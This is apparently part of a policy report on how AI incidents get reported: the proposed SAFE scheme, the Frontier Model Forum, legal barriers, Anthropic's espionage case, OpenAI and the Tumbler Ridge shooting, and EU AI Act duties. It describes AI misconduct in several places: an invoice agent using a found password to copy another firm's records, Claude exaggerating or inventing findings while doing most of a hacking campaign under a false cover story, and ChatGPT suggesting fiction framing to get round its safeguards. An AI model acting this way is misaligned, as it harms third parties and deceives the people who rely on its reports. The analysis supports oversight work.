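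Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report an event whether or not anyone intended it. If an agent attacked a real company because its operator believed the target was a simulation, that belief might explain the attack, but the draft would still require a report.

These criteria are broader than the OECD's definition of an incident in some ways and narrower in others. An agent that enters another company's system and damages nothing would trigger a report under SAFE, although the OECD might class it only as a hazard. An agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake causes harm, but SAFE would probably not cover this because nobody's security failed.

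Members would have to preserve the agent's instructions, the record of its steps, its use of tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Ezell and colleagues found that public databases lack much of this evidence. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, can serve as the agent's flight recorder because everything the agent does passes through it.

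The draft sets these deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warns the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

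The later stages allow time to establish a cause. The 30-day report is the easiest to avoid, because the draft makes it subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", and a cautious lawyer could find such a constraint in almost any serious incident.

SAFE would analyse the confidential reports, look for failures shared by several members and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish tests or rules for detecting an attack, which other companies could use directly. This would fill a gap that coordinated vulnerability disclosure leaves when a flaw has no patch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes an account of an agent that probes a boundary and fails.

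### One incident under both schemes

Suppose the company with the invoice agent has joined SAFE and built the agent on a Forum member's model. A pharmacy asks the agent to find out why a wholesaler has not confirmed a payment. The agent finds an old password in the pharmacy's email, logs in to the wholesaler's internal system and copies the order records of 2,000 pharmacies, including the 400 that use the agent. One of the company's engineers notices on a Thursday morning.

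Under SAFE, the company would warn the wholesaler immediately and tell its own 400 customers by Sunday. The other 1,600 pharmacies would depend on the wholesaler to tell them. The company would save the agent's logs and send SAFE a confidential report by the following Wednesday. If three other members had reported agents that used passwords they found in email, SAFE could recommend that agents get a person's approval before they use a new login. The company would publish its preliminary account within 30 days, unless its lawyers found a reason not to, and would provide an update on its repairs within 90 days.

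The same company could not share anything through the Forum, because it is not a member. It could tell the model's developer, which would decide whether to inform the other five members. The developer might see the agent's behaviour as a sign of dangerous autonomy, or decide that stolen order records are too minor for an agreement about threats to national security and public safety. The Forum has announced no deadline for this decision. If the developer shared the incident, the other members could test their own models for the same behaviour and train them to avoid it. The wholesaler and the pharmacies would not hear about it through the Forum.

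SAFE would therefore do more for the victims and for other companies that deploy agents, while the Forum would reach the people who can change the underlying models. Similarly, if the wholesaler had cancelled the password and the agent had given up, SAFE might have required a report of the near miss. The Forum would have let the developer decide whether to report it, and the developer might never have learned of it.

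### Which developers take part

The alliance had more than 120 members when it published the draft, including Adobe, BlackRock, Intel and Visa. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* announced that Amazon had joined that day. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined the alliance on 9 October 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Members have not necessarily promised to follow SAFE, which was only a proposal when they joined.

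The absence of these four matters more because the harness does not record everything investigators need, contrary to Boitano's claim. The company with the invoice agent could show SAFE when the agent found the password and what it did next, but only the developer has records that could show whether a recent change in the model's training made this behaviour more likely, or whether the developer had seen it in tests. Some of the most serious incidents also happen inside the leading developers' own test environments, where no outside company has a log.

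It isn't clear why the four have stayed out. When reporters asked about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that several big companies had not signed up and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants. He also said Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the debate in Washington over regulating AI, including open models. Nvidia publishes open models itself, so it has a political and commercial interest in the alliance as well as an interest in safety.

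The draft appears to have made little progress since August. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as its current request for comments in early September. In October, Weatherford answered the charge that the alliance was merely symbolic by pointing to how many companies had joined, but he did not claim that they had begun to exchange reports. There is no public sign that the alliance has adopted a final version or that SAFE has received an incident report.

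Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body of their own, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFE). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it would set safety standards without government oversight and could open in late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

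The Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* adds that the planned body would standardise how companies report serious incidents, including what counts as serious and what information they share. If so, the company with the invoice agent might have to describe the same event differently to SAFE and to its model's developer. The body would not cover every leading developer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

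### Competition law and trade secrets

Competing companies have to be careful about what they discuss, because US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Exchanging information is not automatically illegal, but it can be evidence of such an agreement, and it can itself break the law if it helps rivals coordinate prices or products. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not block properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and has little to do with prices or business plans.

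That reasoning fits some of the Forum's categories better than others. A rival learns almost nothing about a company's commercial plans from a jailbreak, but a good deal more from a warning that an unreleased model has become very good at cyberattacks, including roughly how advanced the model is and perhaps when to expect it. If the companies then agreed not to release such a model before a certain date, they would be limiting competition directly, even if they had good safety reasons. The Forum says its arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. Its narrow categories and list of permitted uses presumably help, but outsiders cannot check how staff apply them.

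Some companies want more certainty. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI developers that share information about threats. Critics argue that the leading developers' wider push for coordination is partly meant to protect those developers from smaller rivals. An exemption limited to technical threat information would be less open to this objection than one that also covered agreements on when to release models.

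Sharing information can also expose trade secrets, which the law protects only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company can share a secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing that protection, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Explaining why an agent misused a password might require details of the model's training. A developer may be willing to give those details to five companies under strict limits on use, but not to an alliance of more than 120. Logs also contain information that belongs to customers, such as the pharmacies' orders and emails, and the company may have promised in its contracts not to share it.

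### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A US law already removes some of these risks for cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share *cyber threat indicators*, such as a method of exploiting a security flaw, and *defensive measures*, such as a rule for detecting the attack. If a company meets the Act's conditions, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat, nobody can sue it for sharing. The Act also exempts these exchanges from antitrust law, and a company that gives an indicator to the federal government keeps any trade secret protection the indicator had.

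Congress wrote the Act for threats to information systems, so it covers only part of what AI developers might want to share. It would probably protect a description of how the invoice agent got into the wholesaler's system, but it is less clear whether it would protect an account of how the model's training led to this behaviour. A test result showing that a model can help design a pathogen would almost certainly fall outside the Act, because it does not concern the security of a computer system. Of the Forum's categories, the Act therefore fits threats best and capabilities of concern worst.

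The Act protects the sharing of information but not the conduct that led to it, so the wholesaler could still sue the company over the stolen records.

Companies also can't be sure how long the protection will last. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November with a short extension. A further extension in early 2026 ran only to 30 September 2026, so protection for anything companies share after that date depends on another renewal. These short extensions make it hard to base a permanent sharing arrangement on the Act.

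### Reporting without immunity

SAFE offers no safe harbour of its own. According to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, the draft leaves regulators and affected parties with all their legal rights, so someone suing a company could demand the logs it preserved for SAFE. The article contrasts this with the protection pilots receive under the aviation scheme. Companies in the United States must already preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, so SAFE would change little after an obvious disaster. It would make more difference after a near miss, when a company might otherwise have deleted the logs and written nothing down.

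In the earlier example with invented figures, SAFE would not reduce the company's $1.5 million in added legal exposure. A confidential report would spare the company the $1 million in reputational damage only until an account was published a month later. The company would still have good reason to stay silent. The Linux Foundation says SAFE is not meant to focus on blame or enforcement. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and people wanted to share. Security teams have a tradition of exchanging warnings, but it will be harder to persuade their lawyers to approve a report about what the company's own agent did to someone else.

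In a comment on *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay about SAFE, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer in which AI agents had escaped. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place even if the pilot never reports it, whereas the public learned of the AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. A developer whose agent misbehaves unseen therefore gains much less from immunity than a pilot, who may be caught anyway.

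### The case for an AI ISAC

An information sharing and analysis centre for AI would give companies a permanent organisation with its own staff, rather than a set of guidelines or a contract among a few of them. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security to establish one to help critical infrastructure operators share information about threats to AI security. Banks, hospitals and power companies mostly have such centres already. But if the same AI agent fails at a bank and a hospital in the same week, each sector's centre may see only an isolated failure. A centre for AI could connect the two failures and ask the agent's developer whether it knew of others.

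*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, more than 20 of whom helped to identify and rank priorities for AI security. Dedicated systems for sharing information on threats and incidents ranked second in importance, after a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments and could profit from several of the paper's recommendations, though less obviously from this one. The ranking shows that a small group of specialists wants such a system, but not that an ISAC is the best form for it.

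The proposal has not yet produced a channel that companies commonly use. A year after the Action Plan, the Linux Foundation wrote that there was still no broadly adopted framework for sharing AI failures confidentially. Opening a centre would not settle the legal questions either.

A centre could also leave out those who most need its help. A five-person firm that builds on someone else's model may have nobody to attend meetings or read technical alerts, and may not join at all if the centre charges for membership. It would then run the same faulty agent as a large competitor without getting the warning. The Forum currently excludes such firms by design. The alliance is more open, but the foundation vets applicants. Weatherford defended this by saying that members may not want certain companies or countries to take part. That concern is reasonable, since one dishonest member could sell a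 list of unfixed flaws.

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot, argues in CircleID that a private exchange can protect its reports and still share what it learns. NASA publishes its database of anonymised aviation reports and its safety bulletins. He wants SAFE to do the same by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone other than the company involved can review. He also notes that the draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers" and gives no role to international public institutions, although the categories SAFE chooses may shape how other countries understand AI incidents.

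Accascina wants these institutions involved before any pilot begins, because the founding members will have settled the categories and working relationships by the time it ends. He compares SAFE to ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. The US government began creating ICANN in 1998 but kept some oversight of it until 2016. A wider membership would take longer to agree on anything, which is a real drawback when new incidents keep occurring. But SAFE could publish lessons without a wider membership. The company with the invoice agent could keep its logs and its customers' names confidential while SAFE warned every small firm, member or not, that agents may use passwords they find in email.

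## Reporting misuse: published threat reports and referrals to the police

Developers sometimes learn that a customer is using their AI system to commit or plan a crime. They can then ban the customer, warn the victims, tell the authorities or publish what they found. Anthropic did all four after it caught spies using its model in September 2025. OpenAI banned a user but took none of the other steps, and about eight months later the user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

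### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

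Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated how far the campaign reached, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also told industry partners, though it does not name them or say whether it used a channel such as the Frontier Model Forum's. Anthropic told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

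The exact order is unclear, because Anthropic gives no dates for the individual notices. A victim might have been told on the second day or after the investigation had ended, and "as appropriate" leaves open whether all 30 targets were told at all. Some victims needed a warning much more than an account ban, because a ban does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its lasting access to these victims' systems.

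The 13-page report divides the campaign into six phases, from choosing a target to handing over access, and explains what Claude and the human operators did in each. It also describes how the attackers' method was weakened by Claude's errors. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The report helps readers understand what AI-assisted attacks look like and how far attackers can automate them.

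Anthropic's report is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the group attacked them. Security researchers criticised it because it contains no *indicators of compromise*, the traces an attacker leaves behind, such as network addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of files. Companies that investigate attacks commonly publish these so that others can search their own records for them. A chemical manufacturer that read the report would learn that spies had targeted its industry, but not what to look for. Outsiders also had little to check Anthropic's claims against, including its estimate of how much Claude did and its attribution of the attacks to China.

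Anthropic's report doesn't explain the omission, but there are several possible reasons. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, so many of the fingerprints would also match legitimate security tests. Attackers can also change their network addresses within minutes, and Anthropic may have given the details privately to the authorities and its partners. But private sharing would help only those Anthropic chose to tell, and even old addresses would have let other organisations search their records from September. Anthropic said it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences, so the criticism seems mostly fair.

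### What threat reports select and omit

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 described one case in unusual detail. The company had published a broader threat report in August 2025, and it published another, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026, covering 37 labelled groups. OpenAI and Google publish similar reports on misuse of their models.

According to a Reuters article on OpenAI's February 2026 report (Sophia, 2026), a fake dating service used ChatGPT to write its advertisements and probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Other ChatGPT users posed as law firms and American police officers to cheat people who had already lost money to fraud.

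Another case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* shows how little of an operation a developer may see. The report says that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They also described a much larger effort involving hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the group's own computers. OpenAI learned of this because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the status reports, so a more careful operator would not have appeared in OpenAI's report.

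Anthropic acknowledges that it has the same limit and can only see what people do with Claude. It still concludes that the GTG-1002 case probably reflects how attackers use the leading models in general. That may be true, but one company's data can't establish it.

These reports also can't be used to calculate how common misuse is, because they include only the cases a company chooses to publish and don't show how many accounts it investigated or how many it missed. As with public incident databases, a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more misuse, and here the company choosing the cases is also the one whose product is involved.

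The cases in published threat reports are skewed towards successes. A company can't describe misuse it never noticed, and it has little reason to describe warnings it noticed but decided not to pass on.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

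OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. Edelson, a law firm that has pressed OpenAI over the case, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

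OpenAI had outlined its policy publicly in 2025. The company said it "may" refer a user to the police if reviewers found an imminent danger to other people, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reported that it directed suicidal users to sources of help instead. The policy therefore allowed referrals but did not commit OpenAI to making them, and no Canadian law required them.

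The police had no realistic way to get the information themselves. Under a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gives governments a user's data if they present valid legal process or if it believes an emergency threatens someone's life or safety. But officers can only ask about a person they already have a reason to investigate. OpenAI received ten emergency requests worldwide in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

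Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users failed to detect. O'Leary writes that the company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she repeatedly discussed building and using firearms with ChatGPT between June 2025 and February 2026.

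The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirming that OpenAI approached them after the shooting. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the June ban 11 days after the attack.

### What Canada demanded and what OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February and said the meeting had disappointed them. In a letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago", after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers who saw a risk of imminent violence could now refer a user even if the user had not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

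Solomon then spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March. The table is based on BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, which compares the minister's account of the call with the company's.

| What Canada wanted | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| A direct point of contact with the RCMP | Agreed |
| Local help for users in distress | Agreed |
| A fresh review of accounts it had already flagged, with referrals to the RCMP under the new criteria | Solomon said Altman had agreed; the company did not specifically confirm it |
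| Canadian experts to help identify and review high-risk cases | Agreed to assess how this could work, according to Solomon |
| A report on its new systems for catching dangerous users and repeat offenders, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine | Agreed, according to Solomon |

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) adds that the minister wanted the new review to cover every message flagged in the past year. This was probably his most important demand, because a new threshold doesn't catch people whom reviewers cleared under the old one unless someone rechecks their cases. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI would not say exactly when it had changed its criteria. If it changed them before the shooting, it could have applied them to old bans and found Van Rootselaar's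 account in time.

In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the process in more detail. Automated systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and the more serious cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. OpenAI sets the criteria and can change them at any time.

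Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW quotes British Columbia's premier, David Eby, as calling the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Eby wanted a national reporting threshold for every AI company. The federal online safety bill, C-34, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have protocols for crises involving violence or self-harm, but it would not set a reporting threshold. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that the province had asked for a duty to report violent content to the police, but the federal government preferred to cover reporting in guidelines. The bill was still before Parliament in late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

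### How many innocent people a lower threshold would refer

Deciding which users to report to the police is harder before an attack than it seems afterwards. Reviewers have to pick out a few dangerous people among the many who write about violence because they are angry, frightened, curious or working on a novel. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so even a very rare kind of conversation happens often.

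Suppose a chatbot company flags 100,050 accounts in a year for violent content (the figures are invented). Fifty belong to people who will try to attack someone, and the other 100,000 to people who won't. The table shows what happens under four possible rules.

| Accounts the company refers to the police | Dangerous people referred | Harmless people referred | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
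| Those that show a specific and imminent plan | 20 | 200 | 1 in 11 |
| All those it bans for violent content | 30 | 1,970 | 1 in 67 |
| All those that reviewers can't confidently dismiss | 40 | 5,000 | 1 in 126 |
| Every flagged account | 50 | 100,000 | 1 in 2,001 |

The strictest rule misses 30 of the 50 attackers. If the company refers everyone it bans, it finds ten more attackers but also refers 1,770 more harmless people, or 177 for each additional attacker. Moving to the third rule adds 303 harmless people for each additional attacker, and moving to the fourth adds 9,500. If the police spend ten hours on each referral, they need slightly more than one full-time officer under the strictest rule, about 30 under the third and nearly 600 under the fourth.

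Although the third rule would refer only 5% of the harmless people whose accounts the company flagged, more than 99% of its referrals would be mistakes, because harmless people vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Better reviewing can help more than a different threshold. If reviewers could find the same 40 attackers while wrongly referring only 1% of the harmless people, mistakes would fall from 5,000 to 1,000.

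Van Rootselaar's account belongs in the second row, since OpenAI had banned it after human review. Hardly anyone has proposed what the fourth row describes, though people who warn that lower thresholds would overwhelm the police often have it in mind. The real figures might be better or worse than these, and even OpenAI would struggle to calculate them, because it rarely learns what a user would have done if nobody had intervened.

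### Privacy and prevention

Whether finding one more attacker justifies 177 mistaken referrals depends on what happens to the people wrongly referred. A phone call from a social worker is an annoyance, but armed officers at the door can be traumatic or dangerous. According to Edelson, OpenAI told *The Globe and Mail* that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

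Mistakes can also be hard to undo. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown recalls parents who got into trouble because automated systems mistook a photograph of their child in the bath for child pornography. He also recalls innocent people who struggled to get their names off no-fly lists.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with chatbots. The technology commentator Amber Mac disagreed because chatbots, unlike email services, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive and so take part in the conversation. This case also differs from the email example because OpenAI already scanned conversations and its staff had read Van Rootselaar's. Geist's objection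 therefore applies more strongly to a law that would make companies increase their scanning than to one that would make them pass on the worst of what they have already read.

A duty to report could change how people use chatbots. Someone with violent thoughts may stop confiding in ChatGPT, which might otherwise have encouraged them to get help. Or they may switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation.

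However, a ban without a referral can leave a dangerous person aware that someone has noticed and free to open another account, while their family, school and local police know nothing. A referral might not have prevented the shooting, since the police would have had to find grounds to act and then act effectively. But they could have combined the warning with anything else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not.

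Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He also argues that nobody can tell whether a company's private threshold for reporting works if nobody outside the company can examine it. At the least, companies could publish how many users they refer and how often the police find a real danger. In the letter, O'Leary promised further work on transparency about referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, but this figure does not show how often OpenAI approached the police on its own initiative.

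The reporting of child sexual abuse offers a partial model. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. It says they go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit that reviews them and sends them on to the appropriate police forces. A similar body for threats of violence could compare warnings from several companies and send a mental health team rather than an armed officer where that made more sense. Its job would be harder, because images of child abuse are illegal in themselves, whereas a violent story is usually legal and its meaning depends on who wrote it and why.

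### Why companies report misuse more readily than their own failures

When a company reports misuse, the culprit is an outsider. Anthropic could present itself as the company that caught a group of spies, and much of the blame fell on the spies and the government that allegedly sponsored them. Victims might still argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak, but that is a less direct accusation than saying its product attacked them on its own. The legal and reputational risks that discourage companies from sharing flaws are therefore likely to be smaller when they report misuse.

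A threat report can even help sell the product. Anthropic ends its account of GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence, and mentions that its investigators used Claude extensively. A company benefits much less from reporting that its model broke into a system without being asked.

The same incident can involve both misuse by outsiders and the conduct of the company or its model. Anthropic's report reveals that a fairly simple cover story worked on Claude, but describes this as manipulation by the attackers. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the killer was an outsider, but a full report would also have revealed OpenAI's decision not to call the police and ChatGPT's replies to her. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT helped her with weapon parts and suggested presenting violent requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. OpenAI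 gave her second account to the police but did not publish the conversations.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and survivors and victims' families have also sued. The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat logs secret, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications. Judge Corley refused on 3 December, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy and that the press had already published many of the conversations. She allowed narrow redactions, including practical advice on making weapons. She did not allow OpenAI to redact ChatGPT's alleged replies to requests for violent sexual fantasies, because a central issue in the lawsuits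 is how ChatGPT responded to a troubled user who said she was a minor.

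## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

The channels described so far are voluntary for companies. The EU's AI Act, which became law on 1 August 2024, makes some reporting compulsory. Article 55 covers companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 73 covers companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In the Act, a *provider* develops a model or system and puts it on the market, while a *deployer*, such as a hospital or bank, uses it.

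Both articles require providers to report a *serious incident*. This means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

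The harm must have happened, so the fraudulent transfer that the bank clerk stopped would not count.

### General-purpose models: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly those whose reach or abilities could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also add other models, and it explains in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

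In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, Article 55 requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities "as appropriate". The article does not set a deadline in days or list what a report must contain.

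The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies these details. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out the Code's deadlines, which are mostly the same as those in Article 73.

| What the incident led to | First report under the Code | First report under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
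| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | 15 days |
| A serious incident that is also a *widespread infringement*, which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | No separate deadline | 2 days |

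Under the Code, the time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement and the company's response. The company can leave the analysis of root causes for later. The report resembles the short first notice that Wei and Heim recommend for severe incidents. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It may include similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the first incident. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not stop a victim from suing.

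The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template's fields follow the Code's list, but act legal would have expected a clear field to identify a report as initial, intermediate or final, since a company may have to submit several about the same incident.

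Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but it must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply. For example, it has not promised to report a cyberattack within five days. If it took three weeks to report one, the Commission would have to argue that this was an "undue delay", and would probably cite the Code as the normal standard.

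### High-risk systems: Article 73

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing or running critical infrastructure. The pharmacies' invoice agent would probably fall outside Article 73, however much money it lost, because paying invoices is not a listed purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the current text of the law, requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table are the latest it may report, and they run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer must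 take over the provider's duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply these terms. A system caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in the same form without the system's error. The cause can be indirect. If a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk and a doctor therefore misses an illness, the system's error counts as a cause even though the doctor made the decision. Harm that results from a user's unexpected misuse does not count.

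Other parts of the draft limit what providers must report. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A breach of fundamental rights must be significant and large in scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. The draft's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. A single unfair rejection might therefore not have to be reported, although it could be the first visible sign of a pattern.

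A two-day deadline is difficult to meet when a provider has to decide whether damage is irreversible. The draft advises providers to send an incomplete report if they aren't sure, which Article 73 allows. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives software updates, changes to log files and overwriting training data as examples. This rule partly addresses the lack of evidence that Ezell and colleagues identified in public databases, but it does not require providers to keep detailed logs.

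The draft template for high-risk systems has five sections, starting with administrative information and details of the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Companies that make medical devices or work in sectors with equivalent reporting duties would use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights, because they already report other harms under their own sectors' rules. This saves them from reporting the same death twice, but an authority responsible for AI may not learn that an AI medical device killed someone.

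### What applies in October 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if the discussions fail.

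The Commission could fine a company with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million. That is far more than the $30 million needed to deter silence in the earlier invented example, but the threat of a fine will influence companies only if they expect the Commission to discover what they concealed and to impose a substantial part of the maximum.

The timing of Article 73 is more confusing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. But the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which has applied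 since 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III.

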